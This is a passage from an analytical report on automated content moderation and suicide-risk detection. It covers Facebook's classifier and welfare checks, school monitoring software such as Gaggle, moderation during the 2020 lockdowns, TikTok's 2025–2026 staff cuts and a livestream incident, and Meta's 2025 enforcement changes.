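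An LLM can now read the caption and the account's history along with the content, which should make it easier to distinguish an account that documents war crimes from one that supports the people committing them. It could also recheck the old entries in GIFCT's database far more cheaply than people could have in 2021, but only where a member still has the original file.

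## Suicide risk: Facebook's detection system and monitoring software in schools

Platforms usually want to remove terrorist propaganda, but a message from someone who wants to die is often better left up, because a friend may answer it. Finding the message does no good unless someone then helps. When the software is wrong, the consequences depend heavily on whether a friend, a helpline, a parent or a police officer responds.

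Facebook at first relied on its users, who from 2011 could report a friend's worrying post. The company would then email the post's author an invitation to contact the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, an American crisis service (CBS News, *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*). After several people live-streamed their suicides on Facebook in early 2017, the company stepped up its screening with software that searched posts, comments and videos for signs of risk that nobody had reported (Advisory Board, 2019). In November 2017 it began using the software outside the United States (Rosen, 2017, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*).

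### How the software found a post

Facebook's engineers started with keywords that experts associated with suicide. These also matched remarks that weren't about suicide, such as a student's complaint about having so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. Facebook described the system that replaced the keywords in a 2018 engineering post.

The new classifier learned from posts that friends and family had reported. Posts served as positive examples if a reviewer had judged the writer to be at risk, and as negative examples if the reviewer had cleared them. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, credits the cleared posts with making the system usable. Until then the negative examples had been every other text post on Facebook, and the model flagged too many harmless posts to be useful to reviewers. The cleared posts included many jokes about homework, so the model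 could learn how a joke about suicide differs from a real statement of intent.

The first version cut the text of a post into short runs of words and gave each run a positive weight if it appeared mostly in posts by people at risk, or a negative weight if it appeared mostly in other posts. A second model scored the comments in the same way, because a friend who asks "Are you OK?" already thinks something is wrong. A random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees, then used both scores along with the hour, the day of the week and whether the author had posted on their own timeline or a friend's. Experts had told Facebook that suicidal thoughts were common in the early hours and on Sundays.

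Engineers later added neural networks that could recognise when different words had similar meanings. One was trained only on individual comments on posts that reviewers had escalated for possible help in person. People in immediate danger tended to get comments such as "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew offers to call anytime. The random forest used the highest comment score, the average and several points in between, so one alarmed friend could raise a post's score even if ten others had replied casually. In the best version, text accounted for about 80% of the weight.

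This design has two weaknesses. The software has much less evidence about people whose posts nobody answers, and isolated people may need it most. The model also learned from reviewers' opinions, so if reviewers wrongly cleared a certain kind of post, the model learned to ignore that kind too.

### What reviewers could do

A post that scored high enough went to Facebook's Community Operations team, which also handled users' reports. Software put the most worrying cases at the front of the queue. Rosen reported that these cases reached local authorities twice as fast as others, although some of that difference may be because they were more serious.

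The team included specialists with training in suicide and self-harm. For a video, their tools marked when comments and reports had surged. A reviewer who saw no risk could leave the post alone. If the author seemed to be at risk, Facebook showed them support options the next time they opened the site, such as a helpline number or a suggested message to a friend. If a reviewer thought self-harm was imminent, the company could contact local authorities, and software helped find the right ones. Facebook described a secondary review for these cases but did not define "imminent" in its published accounts.

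In principle, this is a sensible way to expand a system's scope, because the software only chose what people looked at, the most common response was mild, and nobody called the police because of a score alone. But reviewers could see only a post, its comments and perhaps a video. A reviewer who fears being responsible for a death has a strong reason to call the police when in doubt, and Facebook's policy also favored acting. In a statement that Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019) reprinted, spokeswoman Emily Cain said the company had decided to "err on the side of providing people who need help with resources".

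### Why Europeans got the automatic half

Rosen's announcement left out the European Union without giving a reason. According to TheJournal.ie's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021), in early 2019 Facebook approached Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, with a plan to detect users at risk and notify police and voluntary groups. The regulator questioned the plan's legal basis and its safeguards for special category data, the EU's term for sensitive information such as health data. It suggested that Facebook consult European public health authorities before going further, and Facebook paused the plan.

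In November 2020 the company introduced part of the system in the EU. The software could now stop recommending posts that probably broke the company's rules on suicide and self-harm, and automatically delete those it classified as violations with very high confidence (Mosseri, 2020, *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*). It still could not send posts to human reviewers.

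That reverses the usual idea that a person makes automation safer, but it makes more sense as privacy law. A program that hides a post handles content, whereas a reviewer who decides whether to call an ambulance is assessing a particular person's health. The result was still poor for the person in trouble, because software could remove a post before friends had answered it, and nobody at Facebook would read it and offer help unless a user reported it.

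Facebook introduced the rest of the system in Britain in April 2022, after talks with the country's health department and data protection regulator. Mosseri had argued that the delay was harmful, because software had first detected more than 80% of the accounts that Facebook escalated to local organizations and emergency services in the United States between August and October 2020. That figure suggests European reviewers were missing many similar cases, but it doesn't show how many of the American cases were real emergencies.

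Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still says on its page *Suicide prevention* that the technology gets people timely help only "in many countries". The Irish regulator had the power to delay an expansion, unlike the outside groups consulted on terrorist content. It used that power to ask for more analysis, and the public never saw a test of the system.

### Welfare checks and what happened afterwards

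Facebook did publish how often its software led to a welfare check.

| When | Welfare checks or referrals | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | More than 100 | One month, detected by software |
| September 2018 | More than 1,000 | Since the effort began, detected by software |
| Early 2019 | 3,500 | Total so far, flagged by software |
| 2025 | More than 19,000 | One year, all referrals about posts |

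The third number comes from New Atlas' *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns*, and the last from Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). Meta's total for 2025 averages about 52 referrals a day. It seems to include cases that began with a user's report, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

None of these numbers measures how many people were in danger when the police arrived or how they were a month later. If one referral in ten was mistaken in 2025, emergency workers went looking for about 1,900 people who did not need them. If half were mistaken, the figure was about 9,500. Meta has published nothing that narrows this range. The New York Times found some police reports about suicide attempts streamed on Facebook, and Techdirt described the results as fairly mixed. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a later review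 of research, concluded that it would take large, well-designed studies to find out whether such algorithms lower the suicide rate.

The legal scholar Mason Marks argued in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that this gap also harms the software. Medical researchers can follow a patient's record and learn whether a worrying statement preceded a suicide attempt. Facebook usually can't, so it trains its model on which posts led reviewers to call the police. The model could match reviewers' decisions almost perfectly and still be poor at finding people who are about to hurt themselves.

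*Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a longer article by Marks, lists the risks of a mistaken check, including unnecessary confinement, violent confrontations with police, worse mental health and even an increased risk of suicide. Officers may also search a home without a warrant. Someone in despair who expects a reply from a friend may instead find armed officers at the door, and may well decide never to write honestly about such feelings again. Marks has no count of how often these harms occur, which would require the same missing records.

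Even Marks made an exception for live-streamed suicide attempts, where the danger is visible, there may be only minutes to act, and showing a helpline number is unlikely to be enough. The case for a police visit is much weaker when a post is ambiguous and several hours old.

### The medical objection

In February 2019, the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous published the best-known criticism, *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*. They called the effort innovative, praised its ambition and did not object to its aim. Torous had also welcomed Facebook's suicide prevention tools two years earlier, but told Psychiatric News that there was still no data on how reliable or valid such assessments were.

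They complained that Facebook had introduced something like a health intervention without the checks required in medicine. A hospital testing a new way to screen people for suicide risk would normally need outside experts to review the plan and patients to consent. Most of the people Facebook screened didn't know about it, and Torous thought the company might in some ways be experimenting on them.

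American rules allowed this. In a CNN report that CBS News republished, David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, noted that most technology companies fall outside the Common Rule, which governs research on human subjects, and that the health privacy law HIPAA did not cover Facebook either. A clinic would have had to protect the same information.

Facebook replied that speed was crucial and promised to be more open. It also said that detecting posts did not amount to collecting health data, because the software did not measure anyone's overall risk or mental health. In September 2021 the company added a note to its older posts about the system, stating that the algorithms are not intended to diagnose or treat any condition.

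The reply is partly right. Scoring a post is different from diagnosing its author, and Marks reports the company's claim that it deleted low scores within 30 days. But the distinction no longer holds once a reviewer decides that a named person may be about to die and gives that person's details to the police. The Irish regulator evidently thought the system involved special category data.

The critics also disagreed about the remedy. Barnett and Torous suggested that Facebook could improve accuracy by building a model for each user to track that person's risk over time. Marks thought this would be far more intrusive and wouldn't work, because the models would learn from the same poor data and many people attempt suicide on impulse, without any earlier sign. Marks wanted companies to do less of this monitoring. Against these critics, James Toomey called the demand for medical-style regulation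 "misguided and alarmist" in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, though he sympathized with calls for more data.

Toomey reasonably argues that a company shouldn't have to wait years for a trial before showing someone a helpline number. Barnett and Torous's objection is much stronger when the action is a police visit. An outside review board would have asked Facebook to say in advance how it would recognise failure, and the company could have arranged with some police forces to learn what officers found, neither of which would have delayed an urgent call.

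### How well doctors can predict suicide

Medical records contain the outcomes that Facebook lacks, but predictions from them are still weak. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski, Pruitt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of models that estimate a patient's risk, covering 64 models and more than 14 million people in five countries, according to HCPLive. For most of the models, only about 1% of the people flagged as high-risk went on to die by suicide, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Suicide Prediction Modeling*. This is mostly due to the base-rate problem, since suicide is rare even among people in treatment.

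*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes one of the stronger health-record models, which ranked visits to mental health specialists by risk. The top 5% of visits accounted for 48% of the later suicide deaths, and the other 52% followed visits that the model had ranked lower. Even in the top group, only 0.26% of patients died by suicide within 90 days, and 5.4% attempted it.

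A clinic could reasonably use that ranking to decide whom a nurse should phone, but it would be a terrible basis for sending police to 385 homes. In a critical review, *Suicide prediction models* (2019), Kessler and colleagues judged the existing tools suboptimal and discussed how developers might improve them. They also reported that some critics saw no clinical value in such tools.

These results don't translate directly into an error rate for Facebook. The clinical models estimate who will die over the following months, while Facebook looks for people expressing suicidal thoughts now, which is much stronger evidence of present danger. The two settings also differ in what counts as a false alarm. Someone who writes about wanting to die but never makes an attempt may still have needed the helpline, so counting only deaths understates the value of sending a supportive message. Forcing someone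 to stay in hospital requires far more justification than sending that message.

The models in these studies also predate today's LLMs, which can read a long conversation and would rarely mistake the homework joke for a real warning. An LLM should find more people who reveal their distress in writing, but it can't predict an impulsive attempt that nothing in the text foreshadows.

### Alerts to parents

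Meta's basic process for posts has changed little since 2017. Its *Suicide prevention* page still describes software that finds and ranks posts, reviewers who assess them and the use of emergency services when danger is imminent. The company allows people to discuss their own suicidal feelings but tries not to recommend such posts to others. It also quotes Daniel Reidenberg of the prevention group Save.org, who warns that removing someone's post about their pain can mean missing a chance to save their life.

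Meta's larger change in 2026 was to start alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time (Meta, *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Meta announced the alerts in February, while it was defending itself in two trials. The alerts were available to supervising parents worldwide by August.

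Meta set the threshold for alerting parents at "a few searches" after analysing search behaviour and consulting its suicide advisory group, and accepted that some alerts would be unnecessary. It has not published a false-alarm rate. Engadget's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* reports that Meta has not published the exact criteria either. A search for the word "suicide" alone counts, so a student researching an essay could set off an alert. Instagram also blocks the results of such searches, and a curious teenager may try again in different words.

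In July Meta extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. A separate AI system looks for worrying chats, and a person checks each one before Meta contacts the parent. Meta says it will do this while it improves its detection, so the human check may not be permanent. Meta sends the alert even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, so the reviewer can catch clear mistakes but isn't there to resolve the hard cases. OpenAI's ChatGPT can also alert parents.

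| What the software finds | Who decides | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| A worrying post, in most countries | A reviewer | Support options or emergency services |
| A worrying post in the EU, from November 2020 | Software | Fewer people see it, or Meta deletes it |
| Repeated searches by a supervised teenager | Software, by a set threshold | An alert to the parent |
| A worrying Meta AI chat by a supervised teenager | A reviewer | An alert to the parent |

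Alerting a parent is gentler than sending the police and can do more than giving a teenager a helpline number. Meta also tells families before the search alerts begin, whereas it never individually notified the people its software scanned in 2017. According to Engadget, the alert doesn't reveal what the teenager typed. This protects some privacy but leaves the parent little to judge by. The alert may also leave a teenager worse off if their trouble is with that parent.

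Meta has also said it is building a way to contact emergency services about Meta AI chats, for adults as well as teenagers. The company says more than 75 clinicians have helped it improve the chatbot, but they reviewed its replies to teenagers' prompts, not whether the detector identifies the right people. A private chat also lacks the comments from friends that Facebook described in 2018 as part of its strongest signal. A long conversation may make up for that, but Meta would need to test this rather than rely on its record with posts.

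### Monitoring software in schools

Schools use a single system to detect a wider range of problems. Gaggle, an American company, sells software that scans what students write and store on school accounts. About 1,500 school districts use it, according to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by the New West Record. Deepfake Watch reports that the district in Lawrence, Kansas, introduced Gaggle in 2023 to detect depression, suicidal thoughts, drug use, cyberbullying and credible threats of violence.

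Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in the district in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to data AP obtained through a public records request (Fortune, 2025). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The software also flagged photographs by students in a photography class as nudity, and administrators called the students in to explain them. According to EFF, all of the students said the pictures contained no nudity.

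If officials judged correctly, a little over a third of the alerts, roughly 400, concerned something real. That share is much higher than would be expected for suicide alone, because when an event is rare, most alerts for it are false. But the total also includes alerts for bullying, drugs and nudity, some of which are far more common than suicide, so the suicide alerts could be much less accurate than the average. A district needs a separate figure for suicide alerts to decide whether one justifies calling an ambulance.

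In Vancouver, Washington, monitoring software flagged nearly 2,200 students, about a tenth of the district, at least once between October 2023 and October 2024, AP and the Seattle Times found in *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At one arts school, it flagged about a quarter of students. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counselor at another school in the district defended even the less serious alerts as a chance to meet students she might not otherwise know.

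In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under the Baker Act, the state law on compulsory psychiatric examination, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). That is about one for every seven alerts. Without knowing what the doctors found, readers cannot tell whether the software was finding many children in serious danger or adults were sending children to hospital too readily. Critics say that offhand remarks often set off these interventions and that the experience can traumatize a child.

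Police also arrested a 13-year-old girl after her school's software flagged an offensive joke she had made in an online chat with classmates. According to *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*, an AP report in the Morning Sun, her mother, Lesley Mathis, agreed that the joke was wrong but never expected an arrest. Tennessee and Florida require schools to inform police when students hint at violence in any form, according to Futurism. Under such a law, a school that buys better detection software also has to make more police reports, even for a joke it would otherwise have handled with a phone call home.

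### Lives saved

Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF objects that the company devised its own measure of lives saved and keeps the workings of its software secret. Vendors also closely guard their error rates, according to Fortune, so the public learns them only where a school keeps its own records.

Some of those students may well be alive because an adult saw an alert. But a serious alert followed by a safe child doesn't show that the child would otherwise have died. If flagged students had faced the same risk as the highest-risk group of patients in the health-record study, about one death in 385 within 90 days, Gaggle would have had to flag some 2.2 million students and prevent every death among them to save 5,790 lives in that time. The students behind Gaggle's most urgent alerts may have been in far greater danger than those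 patients, in which case fewer flags would have been needed, but the company would have to publish follow-up data to support that.

A fairer test would compare similar schools that adopted the software at different times, and count suicide attempts and hospital stays as well as alerts. It could show whether there were fewer attempts at schools using the software, though not which students the software had saved.

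### When care and discipline share an inbox

A harassment flag concerns something a student may have done to somebody else, so the school should find out what happened, protect the other student, hear both sides and perhaps impose a penalty. With a suicide alert, the student who wrote the message is the one in danger and needs a private conversation, soon, with someone trained for it. There is usually no offence to investigate, and students will learn from any hint of punishment to keep such thoughts off their school accounts.

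The same message also calls for different handling as a disciplinary case than as a sign of suicide risk. A disciplinary case needs a record that others can check, while a counselor needs to keep what a student says about wanting to die as confidential as possible. A principal can wait until the facts of an insult are clear, but someone may need to check on a student who may be suicidal before anyone knows whether the message was a joke. A school can reasonably ask a counselor to follow up ten false alarms to find one real suicide risk, but it should not punish ten innocent students to catch one bully.

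When a single process handles both misconduct and students at risk, staff tend to apply the habits of one to the other. A principal who spends the morning reviewing homework and photographs has less attention for a serious message, and may meet a frightened student in the same office and manner as a bully. Threats involve both problems, because the student may be dangerous, distressed or only joking. If a law requires schools to report every hint of violence to the police, they can't find out which is true first. Facebook's European system from 2020 had a similar fault, because it could hide or delete a post about self-harm as a violation but couldn't refer it to someone who could help the person who wrote it.

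Storing flagged material can also harm students. Gaggle saved screenshots of whatever had set off each alert. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools for information about the flagged material, officials accidentally sent links to the screenshots, which opened without a password. Some of the screenshots contained students' accounts of their own suicide attempts, according to the New West Record.

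## Running with fewer human reviewers: the 2020 lockdowns and TikTok in 2026

Most of the systems described so far rely on people to check what the software finds. In spring 2020 the pandemic sent many of these reviewers home, and the large platforms had to manage with far fewer. TikTok chose to make a similar change in 2025 and 2026, cutting its safety staff on the grounds that software can do more of the work.

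### The spring of 2020

The lockdowns suddenly reduced the number of human reviewers, creating a natural experiment in which moderation results could be compared before and after the change. The comparison is imperfect because companies also altered their software during those months, and people stuck at home may have posted different things. The classifiers of 2020 were much weaker than today's models, so their error rates no longer apply, but the experiment still shows which tasks had depended on reviewers.

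YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company saw when few reviewers were available. YouTube could remove only what the remaining staff could check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let software remove videos that nobody had checked. It chose the second. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted more wrongful removals, and removals of videos its software flagged in those areas more than tripled.

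| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: appeals that restored the video | 25% | 50% |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on terrorism | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |

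The removal totals come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the appeal numbers come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. Human Rights Watch gave a higher first-quarter total, 6.1 million, but removals roughly doubled whichever total is used.

YouTube restored about 160,000 videos, four times as many as in the quarter before, because uploaders filed twice as many appeals and those appeals succeeded twice as often. That is only 1.4% of the videos it removed, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. The true number of mistakes was surely higher, but it can't be calculated from the appeals, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. YouTube had also mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel's account,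 for videos that no person had reviewed, so uploaders had less reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so many owners may not have cared.

According to YouTube's post, reviewers cleared millions of videos in an ordinary quarter that the software had flagged. YouTube was removing about six million videos a quarter at the time, so even two million cleared videos would mean that about a quarter of the flags were wrong. In the spring of 2020, YouTube removed some videos that reviewers would normally have cleared.

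Dropping the strikes was sensible because it reduced the harm each mistake did to the uploader. But it didn't reduce the main harm of removing a witness's recording of an airstrike, which is the loss of the video.

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March, and its enforcement on suicide and self-injury fell by almost half in the following quarter, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reported. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that for this category the company relied heavily on people, both to review posts and to help improve the technology that finds identical or nearly identical copies. The second task may explain why enforcement fell so far, because one reviewer's decision about an image can lead software to remove many copies, which stay online if nobody makes that decision.

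Staffing can't explain the whole decline. Facebook acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, but only 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March. Instagram's counts are somewhat better evidence that staffing mattered. They rose from 277,400 between April and June to 1.3 million in the next quarter, when many reviewers were working again, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). These counts don't measure danger directly, because Facebook said it had given priority to the most harmful posts.

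Over the same months, the amount of hate speech Facebook acted on more than doubled after it expanded automatic enforcement in several languages. The number of mistaken removals is unknown. Facebook was relying most on software that quarter, but it lost much of its ability to find errors because it often couldn't offer appeals. Users could still register disagreement, and staff reviewed many of those cases.

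By August 2020, many Facebook reviewers were working from home and a smaller number were back in offices. YouTube gave no date for a full return and said only that it was assigning reviewers to the highest-impact areas as they became able to work.

### TikTok's cuts

TikTok's cuts are meant to be permanent and were not forced by an emergency. In October 2024 the company told at least 125 of its roughly 500 British safety workers that they might lose their jobs, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). In August 2025 it put more than 400 London jobs at risk, and it made the redundancies that December. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces a platform's content rules (RMIT's *The Repost*, 2026). It has also said it will dismiss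 all 250 of its moderators in Nashville and close the office there, according to LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation's mental health'*.

LBC describes all 400 people who left in London as content moderators, but The Independent reported in October 2025 that TikTok had said most of the affected staff were not front-line moderators. This matters because people who write policy or check the software's work may be harder to replace than people who judge routine videos.

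TikTok's stated reason is that concentrating the work in fewer places and using more AI, outside contractors and specialist teams will make moderation faster and better. Software already takes down 85% of the content TikTok removes, without any human input. Ali Law, TikTok's policy director for Northern Europe, told Jacobs in *TikTok boss defends AI use* that a model that once only recognised a knife can now use context to distinguish a cooking video from a violent encounter. Law also said TikTok makes such changes gradually and under human oversight, so that it can step in if the results fall short.

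Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok from 2022 until losing her job in the London cuts, told LBC that the AI could not make that distinction. She said human teams and the software judged the same footage, and TikTok compared their decisions every week. This resembles shadow running, in which a company records and compares a new system's decisions without carrying them out. Ouazar said the AI improved slowly and the moderators always judged it not ready.

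Ouazar and three former colleagues are suing TikTok, and TikTok stands to save money, so neither side is neutral. Law's claim about the knife is more plausible for the models of 2026. But the model a company can afford to run on every upload may be very different from the best one available. The weekly comparisons would settle much of the argument if TikTok published them.

British MPs tried to get that kind of evidence in October 2025, when the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what the threatened jobs contributed to moderation, whether TikTok had assessed the risks to users, and whether contractors would take over the work. DIGIT reported that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, pointed out that TikTok had recently told the committee about its "tens of thousands" of safety professionals working around the clock. Law replied that the company's own analysis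 showed a benefit for user safety, but did not supply the data or the risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). Onwurah called this a real risk to users' lives. TikTok said the committee's account was inaccurate.

The committee was right that TikTok had not proved its case, but did not prove the opposite either. Onwurah also cited chatbots that had advised people on suicide, but this is weak evidence because giving advice and labelling videos are different tasks.

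In its defence, TikTok cited published statistics showing that more than 99% of the violating content it removed came down before anyone reported it, and more than 90% before anyone watched it. For misinformation alone, TikTok (2026) wrote to the committee in April that the share of removed videos with no views rose from 80.1% at the end of 2024 to 93% a year later. Like YouTube's 98% in 2017, these are shares of what the company removed, so they measure neither precision nor recall. In the same letter, TikTok reported that violating videos fell from 0.7% to 0.5% of everything published. Users may have broken the rules less often, or TikTok may have caught a smaller share of those who did. TikTok also cannot remove a livestream with an audience before its first view.

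According to the letter, TikTok's trust and safety team alone decides what the platform allows and how to enforce it. The team's head reports directly to the chief executive, and advisory councils and a human rights consultancy offer outside views. So neither these advisers nor MPs, who could ask for evidence, had to approve the change.

The committee also wanted Ofcom to do more. In July 2026 the regulator opened an investigation into how well TikTok protects children from harmful content, according to Engadget's *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*. The investigation does not concern staffing. A separate Ofcom report questions how TikTok estimates users' ages. In October Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator had spent about a year and a half writing online safety codes and was about to concentrate on compliance (Digital,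 Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026)).

### The livestream of August 2026

On the evening of 4 August 2026, the celebrity blogger Perez Hilton broadcast acts of self-harm live on TikTok from his home near Miami. Viewers begged him to stop and reported the stream thousands of times, according to LBC, and several people called the police.

TikTok said its automated systems flagged Perez Hilton's livestream within minutes and sent it to the company's American moderation team. The stream still stayed up for about 15 minutes. TikTok disputed reports that it was up for 30 minutes, according to The Advocate's *What we know about Perez Hilton's live-streamed mental health crisis*.

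News reports give two versions of TikTok's explanation for the delay. LBC, citing Vanity Fair, reports that a spokesperson said the moderator got an "error" message when trying to take the stream down. Wells's *TikTok blames 'error' that allowed Perez Hilton livestream to continue* quotes a TikTok statement that blamed "a moderator error". These may describe the same event, but the first suggests that the removal tool failed, while the second suggests that the moderator made a mistake. TikTok would not tell WIRED what the error involved, according to Thred's *How TikTok failed to take down Perez Hilton's livestream*.

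TikTok says it alerted law enforcement immediately. The sheriff's office said in its statement that it had received multiple calls about the broadcast, but didn't say whether TikTok made one of them. Deputies found the house quickly, spoke to relatives outside and kept their distance to avoid a confrontation. Paramedics later took Hilton to hospital, and the family said the next day that he was able to communicate.

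If TikTok's account is right, detection worked and the failure came between the flag and the removal. Either version of the error also points to a weak design, because one failed action by one moderator was apparently enough to keep the stream online. The system could have passed the case to a second moderator after a minute without a decision, or hidden the broadcast until somebody reviewed it. Interrupting a harmless stream for a few minutes is only a minor problem for its owner, so the cost rule would let software hide a stream at a fairly modest score.

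Cutting the feed completely is also risky, because viewers who see an emergency can call for help, and responders may need to know what is happening. TikTok could hide the stream from the public but keep it visible to its own reviewers, who could pass on what they saw.

After the first broadcast ended, Hilton was able to start several more, which suggests that TikTok was slow to block the account once it had identified the danger. TikTok ended each of the later broadcasts within 90 seconds and banned the account. By then the company knew whom to watch, so this doesn't show how quickly it would catch an unknown user.

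Ouazar explained the delay differently. She told LBC that when human teams worked around the clock, someone would easily have seen that the stream should not be on the platform and removed it. Her account is hard to reconcile with TikTok's statement that the software flagged the stream and that the case reached a moderator. There is also no good evidence that the job cuts caused the delay. The stream went to the American team, while Ouazar had worked in London, and TikTok has not said how many moderators were involved.

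Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that works with content moderators, pointed out that TikTok credits AI for its successes but blamed this failure on an individual moderator. Her complaint is fair. A company that reports what its software removes should also report how often that software fails and how long urgent cases wait for a decision.

Ouazar's evidence about the copies is stronger. LBC reported that hundreds of versions were still circulating on TikTok three weeks after the broadcast. Ouazar had reported one of them on 19 August, and TikTok replied an hour later that it had found "no violations". One report can't establish an error rate, and it isn't clear from the reply whether software or a person made the decision. Still, by then TikTok had known for two weeks that the footage broke its rules. Edited versions can escape hash-matching, but a user's report gives the company another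 chance to catch them.

People also reposted recordings on X and Instagram, where TikTok could not remove them. These copies could also harm viewers. The Advocate cites a systematic review of 15 studies of self-harm images online, all of which found harmful effects, including distress and stronger urges to self-harm, although some people also found support in online communities. Removing graphic footage is therefore much easier to justify than removing a written message from someone in despair, and hardly any of the copies would require an urgent decision about whether to send help.

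### What the work does to reviewers

The best argument for automating this work is that it injures the people who do it. Moderators have to watch disturbing videos to the end and identify exactly which rule each one breaks. RMIT, an Australian university, reported in July 2026 that doctors had diagnosed 140 former moderators at one consultancy with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. At another firm, some moderators had become addicted to graphic content or moved towards extreme views because of what they read every day. The rate of PTSD can't be calculated without the number of people examined, but 140 cases are too many to dismiss as individual misfortune.

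Milder protections may not be enough. Meta lets reviewers blur images and remove the colour, but RMIT cites a recent Australian study that casts doubt on how well this works. When software judges a graphic video correctly, nobody has to watch it. The gain is largest for copies of footage that people have already reviewed. Hundreds of reposts of the August livestream, for example, should not need hundreds of people to look at them. Using software for this work helps both safety and workers' health. Ouazar said TikTok made a similar case to its moderators, presenting their help in training the software as a way to shield them from the worst material.

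Ouazar and the unions reply that TikTok is using AI to get rid of workers it should have looked after. She says staff in London had begun to unionise over low pay, poor conditions and too little psychiatric support before the layoffs. TikTok denies that the cuts were related to the union talks, The Independent reported. In an open letter to MPs, *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, the TUC (Britain's trade union federation) and online safety campaigners called for an investigation into the plans.

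The unions also argue that some of the work will move abroad. According to a Sky News report carried by Channel 103, agency workers in other countries were due to replace some of the London moderators, and the TUC warned of gruelling conditions and poverty pay in places such as Kenya and the Philippines. If a moderator in Nairobi watches a video instead of a moderator in London, the company has only moved the harm to someone else, possibly in a place where psychiatric care is harder to get.

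Building the software has exposed people to the same material, because models learn from human judgments. RMIT describes one person who spent days pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile to test Meta's AI safeguards. Today's models may need fewer new examples, so this exposure should fall, but companies still need people to check the models' mistakes.

The job may also get worse for the reviewers who remain. If software handles the clear cases, a larger share of what they see will be ambiguous or urgent, with fewer routine videos in between. A company that cuts its moderation staff for health reasons should spend some of the savings on shorter shifts and better care for the rest. TikTok says it spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025, but it did not tell MPs in its letter how much of that went to psychiatric support.

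## Meta's move to AI-first enforcement in 2026

Meta is replacing reviewers with software on a larger scale than TikTok is, but it first cut back on automation. In January 2025 the company decided that its software was removing too much and narrowed what it scanned for. In March 2026 it announced that new systems would gradually take over much of its enforcement, including the search for terrorist content.

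### Less scanning from January 2025

Until then Meta had used software to scan for violations of all its rules. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that this had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The software would now concentrate on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta would mostly wait for users to report lesser violations.

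Meta's own estimates supported Kaplan. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Staff turned off automated systems that made mistakes too often, raised the thresholds of others, and began to require several layers of review for some removals.

The table shows the results from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the third-quarter report, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Prevalence is the estimated share of what people view that breaks a given rule.

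| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | Halved in the US | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | Down more than 75% in the US | Increased | The effort to reduce mistakes |
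| July to September 2025 | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Increased | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October to December 2025 | Steady, except during a brief bug | 0.15–0.16%, down from 0.19–0.20% | Adjusted detection software |
| April to June 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

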